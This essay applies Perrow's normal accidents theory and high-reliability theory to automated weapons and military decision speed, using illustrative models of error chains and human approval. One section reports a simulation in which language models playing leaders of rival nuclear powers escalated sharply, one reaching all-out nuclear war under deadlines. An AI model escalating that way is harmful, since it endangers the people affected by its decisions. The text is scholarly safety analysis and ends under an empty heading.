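# Normal accidents theory and automated conflict: does faster decision-making tighten coupling?

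## The two theories: normal accidents and high reliability

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that some technologies will sooner or later have accidents that nobody foresees or can stop in time, however hard people try to prevent them. The main rival view, high-reliability theory, comes from researchers who studied organizations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They attributed this record to how the organizations train, share authority, check and learn. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, scholars of military safety have mostly framed their debates in terms of these two theories.

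For armed forces, the disagreement is about whether anything stops a machine's mistake from spreading. A radar computer might take a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile, or a program that guards a network might take routine traffic for an attack, and act on the misreading. A person may then look again and call off the launch, a second sensor may give a different reading, or the order may take so long to arrive that somebody notices the mistake first. Anything that delays or absorbs an error before it causes the next event is a buffer. The worry is that fast machines use up the time that many buffers depend on.

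Automated conflict covers military and security work in which a machine's assessment of a situation can lead to force or a countermeasure with very little time for a person to intervene. It includes air and missile defence, warning systems for nuclear attack, autonomous weapons (which would select and attack targets on their own), and attack and defence on computer networks. These systems have little in common in their engineering.

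### Three Mile Island

The plant had two main water circuits. One carried heat out of the reactor core, and the other absorbed that heat and turned to steam to drive the turbine. In the early hours of 28 March 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked through a seal in the equipment that purified the steam circuit. The water got into an unrelated system and probably set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps. The turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days before, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. *Book Review*, a detailed university summary of Perrow's book, counts four failures, including these two.

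With nothing carrying the heat away, the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped, according to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, an account from the US National Academies. That ended the chain reaction, but the core still gave off as much heat as a 55-megawatt reactor through decay, which cannot be switched off. Rising pressure had meanwhile opened a relief valve, which stuck open when it should have closed after the pressure fell. The last failure was a light on the control panel that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut while cooling water ran out through it.

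All four failures occurred within the first 13 seconds. According to Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), which retells the story for a military readership, the operators discovered the closed emergency valves after eight minutes and the stuck relief valve only after two hours and 20 minutes, when about a third of the coolant had gone. They took roughly 650 times as long to work out the machinery's dangerous state as the machinery had taken to reach it.

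In the meantime, some of the operators' actions made matters worse. They cut back the emergency water supply to the core because they had been trained to fear overfilling a tank that absorbs pressure shocks. About 32 minutes in, instruments showed water leaving the core at more than 700°F, beyond the top of their range, and the operators concluded that the instruments had failed. A few minutes later they switched off the pumps that were clearing water from the floor of the reactor building, without asking where the water was coming from. (Both details are in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.) More than half of the core melted. Perrow thought the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who came fresh to the problem about two hours into the accident.

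Perrow's verdict was that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", which *High reliability organizations* (2019) cites as typical of his pessimism. The verdict is open to challenge, because within half an hour the panel showed correct readings and people explained them away. It can be defended on the grounds that the operators had formed their picture of the accident from early misleading signs, such as a false "valve closed" light, and judged every later sign by that picture, so they had some reason to distrust a reading that didn't fit.

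Perrow's own work provides material for a harder objection. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), his first full statement of the idea, describes an accident in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve of the type that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators there would also do. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the staff found the valve quickly. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo asking the company to warn other plants. The memo was still moving between departments when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow thought nobody in particular was at fault, because utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and it is clear only in hindsight which one mattered. A high-reliability theorist would see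 the same memo as evidence that the organization did not learn. It is hard to settle this disagreement from one accident, and almost every military case presents the same difficulty.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow drew two variables from the accident. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that operators cannot see or readily understand, as when the leak stopped the pumps. Tight coupling is the absence of slack between steps, so that a change in one part affects the next before anyone can delay, reorder or replace a step. The next three failures showed tight coupling because they happened before anyone could investigate the leak.

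Perrow listed the features of each. In complex systems, parts sit close together even when they belong to different steps of the process. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) gives the example of an oil tanker on the Mississippi that grazed a sunken wreck. The wreck happened to gash the hull where a cargo tank shared a wall with the pump room. Although no designer had linked the cargo to the engines, oil seeped into the pump room, then past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where the heat turned it into explosive gas.

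Complex systems also have common-mode connections, in which several supposedly independent parts depend on one thing, so that one cause can disable them all. For example, if a heat exchanger cools one circuit and warms another, its failure affects both. Scharre argues that a thousand autonomous weapons of the same type may share one flaw and fail together, whereas a thousand soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. Complex systems also have controls that interact and feedback loops, which carry an effect back to an earlier stage. Their operators often have to infer what they cannot measure. At Three Mile Island, they had to infer the level of coolant in the reactor because there was no gauge for it.

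Size and sophistication don't make a system complex in Perrow's sense. He classed the production of fighter aircraft as linear, his word for the opposite of complex, because its steps follow one another in a visible order. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear. *Book Review* gives rough figures of 90 percent for accident-prone systems and 99 percent for others.

The marks of tight coupling are easier to recognize:

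- Delays are impossible. A chemical reaction does not wait while somebody looks up the procedure.
- The order of steps cannot change.
- Only one method leads to the goal.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people.
- Buffers and substitutes exist only where somebody designed them in beforehand.

The last of these matters most for automation. In a loosely coupled system people stumble on buffers or improvise them, and so recover from failures that no designer thought of. In a tightly coupled one they mostly have to make do with what the designers foresaw. (Mostly. At Three Mile Island the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One soon failed and the other ran for days.)

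Speed has been part of the idea from the start, since Perrow first describes tight coupling as processes that "happen very fast and can't be turned off". But coupling depends on how fast a process runs relative to human thinking and on whether anything can hold it up, so speed alone is not enough. A computer that identifies a target in a millisecond and then waits for an officer's signature is fast but still quite loosely coupled to the launcher. Removing the signature requirement would tighten the coupling, even if the computer got no faster.

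Because the variables are independent, they give four combinations, and Perrow placed a couple of dozen kinds of system on a chart of them.

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: if one part gives way everyone understands why, but nobody can isolate the damage | A chemical plant: waste heat from one stage feeds another, and the reactions cannot pause |
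| **Loose coupling** | A post office: the steps are plain, and mail can wait | A university: odd interactions are common, but another teacher can step in and a dean can retract a bad decision |

Perrow placed military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in the tightly coupled, complex corner of his chart, along with nuclear power plants. By his account, the systems that governments use to detect a nuclear attack belong to the class most exposed to accidents that no one can understand as they happen.

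Perrow's chart is less reliable than its fame suggests. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the accident figures do not match it. Nuclear weapons are among the systems it rates as most complex and tightly coupled, yet in more than 60 years none had detonated by accident. Commercial aircraft are in the same group and have a remarkably good record, while mining, which Perrow placed much lower, has always been dangerous. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. They propose examining particular designs instead of classifying whole industries. Air traffic control is safe, they say, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling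 by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller's mistake to be noticed before it does harm. Perrow used the same example in much the same way, so this is a weaker refutation than it sounds. But it does mean that "missile defence" or "cyber defence" has no fixed place on the chart, because a battery that holds fire until a person approves belongs in a different place from one that does not.

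Perrow later narrowed the theory. He had thought that computers storing years as two digits could set off a worldwide chain of failures at the start of 2000. Many computers did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had believed. The theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as one plant or one aircraft, and these may have only loose ties to each other. Opposing armed forces do not fit this distinction neatly, because they share no wiring but each reacts to what the other does.

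### What "normal" and "inevitable" mean

The theory covers a small class of accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that people could foresee. In a system accident, or normal accident, as Perrow also called it, several failures, often small, interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. Component failure accidents are far more common. American nuclear plants filed around 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these described accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5 or 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents, which is 15 to 30 a year. *Book Review* tentatively concludes that no accident at an American plant had by then hurt anyone other than the people working there.

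The distinction is worth keeping because complex, tightly coupled systems can also have accidents that are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* concludes that this was not a normal accident because, although the system was complex and tightly coupled, the cause was well understood and a repair existed.

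Perrow used the term "system accident" strictly. He did not apply it to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas release at Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) he also excluded the Fukushima meltdown, because the operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. There he defines a normal accident as one where everyone tries very hard to play safe, but the combination of complexity and coupling brings the system down anyway. Even Three Mile Island fits this definition only with difficulty. Perrow concedes in the encyclopedia article that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed that trying harder might only have postponed one.

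The word "inevitable" causes most of the confusion about normal accidents theory. Perrow used it to describe a property of the system, and explicitly not how often accidents happen: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." If parts can interact in more ways than anyone can list, some combination of failures that no safeguard covers will eventually occur, though it may take a long time. If the coupling is tight, nobody will catch it in time. Catastrophes are rarer still, since they need further bad luck, such as wind in a harmful direction or a crowded town nearby.

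A claim that accidents will eventually happen, with no rate attached, is almost impossible to refute, because a long safe record does not count against it. Perrow's numerical predictions had mixed results at best. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed in two years, but by his own classification it was not a normal accident. For automated weapons, the theory is more useful in a comparative form that has observable consequences: other things equal, a design with more hidden interactions and less slack will turn more small failures into large ones.

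### Who should be in control

Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both central and local control, which an organization can hardly provide at once. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast along a fixed path, only the top of the organization sees the whole system, and the response has to be immediate and uniform. Complexity requires local control because when small failures combine unexpectedly, only the people closest to the equipment have a chance of working out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act on it. Perrow found that managers and designers tended to choose central control, partly because they liked it, though he granted that immediate central responses had real advantages.

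People in the early American space program argued openly about this. The designers of Project Mercury wanted a capsule that ran automatically, with controllers on the ground and a passenger who did little. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, could use the thrusters and press the abort button, though the abort could also have been automated. Engineers reasoned that people close to a disturbance cannot act quickly enough, or with enough understanding, so machines should do as many of their tasks as possible.

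The same reasoning now supports automated weapons, and it suggests that automation belongs on the centralized side of Perrow's dilemma. A machine that fires by itself may be at the front, but it carries out decisions that distant programmers and commanders made earlier, without seeing the situation. Its response is uniform and immediate, which suits tight coupling. The local person who might have noticed something odd is no longer there, or has only a screen and a few seconds in which to judge.

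Perrow proposed abandoning systems that combine complexity, tight coupling and the power to kill hundreds of people at once, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. In practice this could mean building smaller plants, building plants further from cities, or moving pools of spent nuclear fuel away from reactors. By 2012 he put most of his hope in modular design, which keeps a failure inside one module. He had little faith in adding more safety devices, because they are also parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

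Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's argument about backups but think his conclusion was too pessimistic, because backups were the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or decouple its parts. This criticism is only partly fair, because Perrow often recommended decoupling. The two sides differ mainly over what decoupling sacrifices. Tight coupling makes a power plant more efficient and may let a weapon fire first, so someone has to decide how much of that advantage to give up.

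### The high-reliability view, and what each theory predicts about speed

High-reliability theorists studied how hazardous operations avoid accidents. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other such operations, and found skilled people who put safety high among their goals, paid attention to small problems and learned from them. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times but did not. Later work by Karl Weick and others listed the habits involved: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, close attention to operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to whoever knows most. High-reliability theorists also offer this deference as their answer to Perrow's dilemma. They argue that a good organization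 moves authority to the expert on the spot when trouble starts and back again afterwards, so authority need not stay permanently at the centre or at the edge. They also value redundancy in both people and equipment, whereas Perrow distrusted it.

On Perrow's theory, faster decisions would first remove accidental buffers, such as a colleague who happens to walk in, a second telephone call, or a pause in which someone notices that a number looks wrong. Designed buffers would remain, but designers cannot provide for interactions they have not imagined. People would not understand strange events any faster. More small failures should therefore run their full course, in careful units as well as careless ones. Good training would reduce component failures but leave system accidents largely unchanged.

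If the rival theory, high reliability, is right, a unit that drills constantly, reports its near misses and lets a junior expert stop the machine should do clearly better than a careless unit with the same equipment at the same speed. People can do much of the thinking in advance, in exercises, so that in the moment they only have to recognize a pattern and react. This is plausible as long as they have time to react. But most of the habits on Weick's list require someone to notice a problem and act while it still matters, and a machine can finish before then. At such speeds, the theory could hold only if the whole effort moved to an earlier stage, to the people who test the system, set its limits and decide when to switch it on.

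*Machine Failing* argues that both theories start too late, with systems already in service, after the important choices have been made during design and purchase. It cites one study of military aviation mishaps in which concept development alone accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that bear on safety. On this view, accidents should depend heavily on whether the eventual operators had a say while the software was still easy to change. This is compatible with either of the older theories and is a useful check on both, because a confusing display can look like a system accident to Perrow and like poor training to his opponents.

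The cleanest test would compare units of different quality on the same machine, and then the same unit with the machine slowed down. Armed forces seldom publish such comparisons. Most of the evidence consists of single accidents and near misses, which are hard to interpret. The best-known attempt to judge between the theories, the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear forces, supported Perrow's. Yet Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could be read as proof of how lucky the country had been or of how well its defences worked.

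## What faster decisions do to coupling

Perrow's first mark of tight coupling is that a process cannot be delayed. Faster decisions still leave delay possible, but they make it more damaging to performance. If a sensor, a computer and a launcher together need one second, and an officer needs twenty to check their work, the check takes about 95 percent of the total time and becomes the obvious step to remove. According to War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, the steps from finding a target to striking it will become faster and more complicated, and human delays will severely degrade the performance of such systems.

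Faster decisions affect slack more directly, at least slack in time. The effect on supplies is mixed, because a battery that fires faster runs short sooner but stops firing once it is empty. Slack in people could increase or decrease. Automation can free a crew for other work, but *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes gave users substantially more mental work and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing when they had to step in quickly.

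Perrow's other marks of tight coupling have little to do with speed. A ship with a gun, two kinds of missile and a spare radar has three ways to hit an incoming target and a backup sensor, however fast its computer runs. The order of the steps depends on the design. But speed does affect whether anybody can use the alternatives. A computer can switch within milliseconds to a spare that engineers connected in advance, while a crew that has to think of a substitute may need minutes. Engineers could therefore speed up a system and loosen its coupling in the same redesign, if they knew what to check for and added checks that work as fast as the rest of the machine.

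### A simple model

Some arithmetic makes the relation between speed and coupling more exact. The numbers are purely illustrative, with no real weapon behind them.

Suppose a machine starts to act on a false picture, for instance by treating friendly aircraft as hostile. Correction time is the time from that error until its effects stop, including the time needed to detect the error, understand it, decide what to do and get the order through. If the machine takes *r* actions per unit of time and correction time is *T*, it takes about *r* × *T* further actions before it is stopped. With one action every ten minutes and a correction time of five minutes, this gives 0.5, so people will often stop the machine before it acts again. With one action per second it gives 300, even though the people are just as quick and competent.

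Five minutes isn't a slow response to an unfamiliar fault. Scharre recounts that the Apollo 13 astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings, even though the crew had heard a bang and felt a jolt. A system that acts once per second could take about a thousand more actions in that time.

The product *r* × *T* is only a rough guide to damage. Some actions after the error may be correct, and a launcher with eight missiles cannot fire 300. People also tend to notice a rapid failure sooner than a slow one, though they may not understand it any sooner. But if fifty units run the same faulty software, the total is fifty times as large. Scharre's account of an autonomous weapon's "damage potential" includes its ammunition, geographic reach and warhead power, as well as the pace of engagements and the time before anyone can correct it.

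### When one action provokes another

The model so far includes only mistakes that no earlier action provoked. But an action may also provoke others, as when one battery's launch leads a neighbouring battery to fire, or the other side shoots back. Let *k* be the average number of further actions that each action provokes. On average, the original action provokes *k* others, those provoke *k* × *k*, and generation *n* contains *k*ⁿ actions. The action interval is the time between an action and the next one it provokes. The number of generations that fit into the correction time, *T*, is *T* divided by the action interval.

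Take *k* = 1.5 and a correction time of 20 minutes. With a ten-minute action interval, two generations fit, and the latest contains 1.5² = 2.25 actions. With a one-minute interval, twenty generations fit, and the latest contains 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The totals, counting the original action, depend heavily on *k*:

| Average number of actions each one provokes | Total after 20 minutes, ten-minute interval | Total after 20 minutes, one-minute interval |
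|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | about 10,000 |

If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out at any speed. At 0.8, it averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 actions even if nobody intervenes, and speed affects only how soon they happen. If *k* is above 1, the chain grows until something stops it, and how far it gets depends on the ratio of correction time to action interval. Faster decisions therefore tighten coupling when they shorten the action interval relative to correction time. If a new system made both ten times shorter, the chain would contain as many actions as before but end sooner.

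Nobody knows the value of *k* for a real confrontation, and it surely varies. Most border incidents do not start wars, which suggests that *k* is usually below 1 and gives a serious reason to doubt the table's most alarming results. However, *k* may be low partly because people have had time to wonder whether a shot was a mistake. If so, faster responses would raise *k* as well as shorten the interval. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, an essay that applies Perrow's framework to AI, predicts that coupling will tighten as algorithms come to interact directly.

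Limited evidence also suggests that people react more harshly to a machine's mistake. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, report an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg on a hypothetical accident that killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the adversary's weapon was AI-enabled than if only a human operator was involved. People who favour retaliation in a survey might not retaliate in a real crisis, but the result points towards a higher *k* for automated forces.

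Better software would mostly reduce errors. Halving the error rate would halve the number of chains, but each would run as far as before. In the bottom row of the table, the shorter interval makes the average chain about 2,100 times as large, so even a hundredfold cut in errors would not offset the increase. But software that also helps other units recognize a mistaken shot and hold their fire would lower *k*, and a modest reduction from 1.5 to 0.8 would help more than any plausible gain in accuracy.

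A low error rate can also be misleading when a system has many encounters. Scharre imagines policymakers who reasonably conclude that a weapon is fairly safe because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces. If a campaign brings millions of encounters with friendly forces, the weapon could still hit them hundreds of times. A faster system handles more encounters in a day, so it makes its next error sooner even if it is just as accurate.

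### The person who approves each shot

Scharre argues that a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, is a buffer in Perrow's sense because the approval "decouples each engagement from the others". The person may well approve the first wrong shot, but the machine cannot fire again until somebody has had a chance to see the result. This prevents it from taking hundreds of further actions while people work out what is wrong.

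Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radars find and track the incoming rounds, and the computer sets a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The no-fire zone is a buffer that works at machine speed against a danger the designers foresaw, while the person is there to catch dangers they did not foresee. One operator described the human's job as pressing the button that authorizes the weapon to track and destroy the target, which could easily become a habit. Scharre accepts that without training and a culture of active participation, the human is in the loop in name only. In that case, the approval takes time without providing a buffer.

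With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems with such a mode in 2016. The *r* × *T* calculation again applies in full. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to recognize a fault and hit the switch is a good safeguard on a weapon that fires once a minute but a poor one on a weapon that fires every second. Scharre compares the situation to a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control".

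How the supervisor stops the machine matters too. The crews of these defensive systems were on the same ship, base or vehicle, so they could physically disable the weapon. A remote supervisor has to stop it through software and a radio link. An enemy who broke into the software might both cause the wrong engagements and block the order to stop them, which would be a common-mode failure.

Chess gives a rough idea of how much time a person needs to be useful. Scharre wrote that teams of a human and a program played better than either alone, but not when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. At that pace the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected the time needed to rise as programs improved, until people added nothing at any pace. This weakens the case for using a human to improve the machine's ordinary decisions more than the case for using one as a fail-safe.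 A chess program doesn't mistake its own pieces for the opponent's, and the person at the launcher is meant to catch that kind of gross failure.

### Three anti-radar weapons with the same fault

Scharre's comparison of radar-homing weapons shows the effect of approval most clearly. He supposes that they all use the same seeker and targeting program, and that the program mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

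The HARM is a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and its sensor covers only a small area, so it can hit the wrong object only if that object is in the area during that time. If that happens, the crew can decline to fire the next missile.

The Harpy is a loitering weapon. It circles for more than two and a half hours over a wide area, looks for a radar and dives into it. Like the HARM it can destroy only one target, but it has far more opportunity to find a wrong one. The crew can stop launching Harpies after a mistake but may be unable to call back those already in the air. (If they had launched one every five minutes and learned of the mistake after an hour, there would be about a dozen of them.)

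An armed drone that chooses its own targets could search as freely as the Harpy but would carry several missiles. It might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles. With the faulty program, it could attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of ammunition. Scharre then changes only one feature, requiring the drone to radio each target back, perhaps with an image, and wait for approval. It can still search just as widely, but its potential for damage falls to about that of the HARM.

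The HARM is the fast weapon of the three, yet it is the least dangerous if the program fails. Coupling depends on how many engagements can follow the error before anyone can prevent the next one, and the missile's speed hardly matters. By this measure, a slow drone that nobody can reach is very tightly coupled.

The drones in this thought experiment were hypothetical in 2016, and Scharre offers no accident figures for any of the weapons. The thought experiment also assumes that requiring an operator's approval helps. An operator who sees only a blurred image might approve the same wrong targets that the program would have chosen. Even then, the operator could stop after the first report of a mistake, whereas the autonomous drone could not.

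Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon doesn't come back. But a commander could send a drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If the drone were free to fire on its own, it might in effect determine whether hostilities began.

Correction time can thus grow for reasons unrelated to fast computers. An enemy may jam the radio link. UNIDIR points out that a commander may also choose radio silence, to preserve surprise, over the ability to monitor the weapon and shut it down. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University notes in *The Politics of Speed* (2026) that nobody can correct errors in mid-mission when the decision-making sits inside a cruise missile or submarine. The correction time for such a weapon is the time left in the mission.

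### Does automation buy time?

Automation could plausibly loosen coupling. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes both sides of the debate about nuclear forces. Some scholars fear that autonomous systems decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people can step in. Others expect better early warning to detect an attack sooner and more accurately, giving leaders more time to think. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expects both better detection and analysis and, in some uses, less time for verification and political judgment.

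In the model's terms, the optimists argue that machines shorten correction time. They are partly right, since sensors can detect a problem sooner and networks can carry an order faster. Suppose that 5 of the 20 minutes are spent on detection and communication, and 15 on people working out what has gone wrong. If machines cut the 5 minutes to half a minute, correction time falls to 15.5 minutes. With *k* = 1.5 and a one-minute interval, the latest generation then contains about 540 actions instead of 3,300. That is a real improvement, but it is still about 240 times the 2.25 actions of the slow case. To get back to 2.25, people would have to work out what has gone wrong in under 2 minutes instead of 15.

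The main question is whether AI can speed up that thinking, and there is little evidence on it. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked technology and regional experts to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system. They needed to understand why it made its recommendations before they could trust them, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, which gave them more to consider. Fake videos also slowed the process, because participants had to judge whether a clip was real and how the public would interpret it. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI may save time on analysis but still make the decision slower.

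This was one workshop with a hypothetical assistant, and people who had used such a system for years might question it much less. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training partly for that reason. But familiarity saves time partly by reducing checking, which shrinks the buffer. They also worry that a group short of time might go along with the machine, whose presence one participant compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

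*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI's ability to act very quickly may be a weakness in crises, where leaders often have to slow events down until tempers cool. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects a race to leave less time for decisions in a crisis, but allows that delegating to AI could make those decisions more rational. It also cites the objection that, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a program that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

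### Speed by choice and speed by necessity

Much of the disagreement about whether automation gives people more time to decide goes away once it is clear who sets the pace. An attacker's missile sets a deadline for the defender. QOSHE's column *When it comes to nukes and AI* puts the flight time of a nuclear missile from Russia at about 30 minutes. After detection, confirmation and a briefing, an American president might have two or three minutes to decide whether to launch in return. If better sensors and faster briefings saved five minutes, the president would have seven or eight. The missile's flight time would not change, so every minute automation saved would be available for thought, provided the warning was true.

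Even this deadline is partly a choice. It applies to a country that plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, but a country that could absorb the attack and still retaliate would have much longer. A ship or base under rocket attack has less choice. Scharre thinks supervised automatic defences are clearly valuable there, because a saturation attack, in which many weapons arrive at once, could overwhelm human operators. Waiting for human approval loosens the coupling, but the ship may be lost because of the delay.

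He finds the case much weaker for autonomous weapons that target people. Attackers on foot approach so slowly that the time an operator takes to authorize a shot makes almost no difference. An army that removed the operator from these weapons would tighten the coupling and gain very little.

When users set the pace, they need not use the time they save to think. A commander whose staff finds a target ten minutes sooner can think for ten minutes longer, strike ten minutes earlier, or take on another target. Only the first adds a buffer, and fear of the opponent favours the other two. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds the same pattern in attacks on computer networks. Individual steps are very fast, but whole operations are much slower because people and bureaucracies have to decide what they want and what they will risk. The pace of an operation depends more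 on boldness and willingness to delegate than on the technology. The paper adds that fear of an adversary's AI may speed up delegation more than any advance in what AI can do. One side's choice to move faster then makes the other side feel it must do the same.

Marwala proposes deliberate friction, through extra validation steps in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command, and limits on how quickly models can update themselves without human oversight. These measures would lengthen the action interval. He acknowledges that a delay of three seconds can be critical against hypersonic missiles or cyberattacks. Friction is therefore easiest to defend where decisions don't need to be fast.

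A government may also tighten the coupling on purpose, for reasons unconnected with speed. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to consider a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO out. In all three groups they found some evidence, "albeit somewhat inconsistent", that a nuclear threat is more credible or more effective when an automated system would carry it out. A leader who can no longer call off the launch is less likely to be seen as bluffing. On this logic, the threat works because there is no buffer, so better sensors would not persuade such a leader to restore one.

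Recent work on how time pressure affects AI models is suggestive but hard to interpret. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 9 open-ended and 12 with a deadline. The models chose from a ladder of actions that ran up to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (past the threat of strategic strikes) with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 either way. More time may therefore not reduce escalation, since it is a buffer only if someone uses it to reconsider.

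Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the rest of the story. The deadline was also a final turn, after which the losing side could not recover, and the models went through the same stages of reflection, forecast and decision on every turn. The games therefore test how a model acts when it has one last chance, which is somewhat different from having less time to decide.

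The simulation illustrates how little room for error remains near the top of the escalation ladder. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents and misunderstandings. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times under a deadline. In each case, such an accident raised its choice to 1,000, once from 725 and once from 950. The larger jump, 275 points, would have raised a choice of 175 to about 450, where the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins.

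## Aircraft carriers and submarines: the case for high reliability

A buffer of a few seconds can be enough if people are ready to use it. The strongest military evidence for this comes from American aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a moving deck among fuel and live bombs. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) started from Perrow's prediction that such organizations would eventually fail badly, but they thought that a few, including the carriers, had error rates close to zero.

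The three were academics at the University of California, Berkeley, and they gathered their evidence mostly by watching. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, describes how they followed two carriers, the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson, over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They typed up notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value at first, because a researcher has to know the basics of a place before knowing what to ask. (One of the team tried arranging aircraft on the ship's deck model and jammed it so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard.)

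The crews they watched were young. About half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues came to think that the turnover partly helped, because nearly everyone was teaching or learning a job at any moment, and newcomers questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. But this depended on time at sea. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training period to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult ocean exercise. They managed, but at visibly higher risk to people and equipment.

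The best figures concern the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing jet by its tailhook. Crews have to set the engines connected to the cables for each aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook out, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Teams in separate compartments set four engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people may be listening for a mistake. Because the teams work apart, they can all be wrong at once only if the tower gives them a wrong setting, and the tower has its own checks.

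By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced personnel recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet over twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million settings without a serious error, so the Enterprise's clean record is what one might expect of an ordinary American carrier. The fleet's error rate is more impressive, though it relies on people's memories.

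### How authority moves

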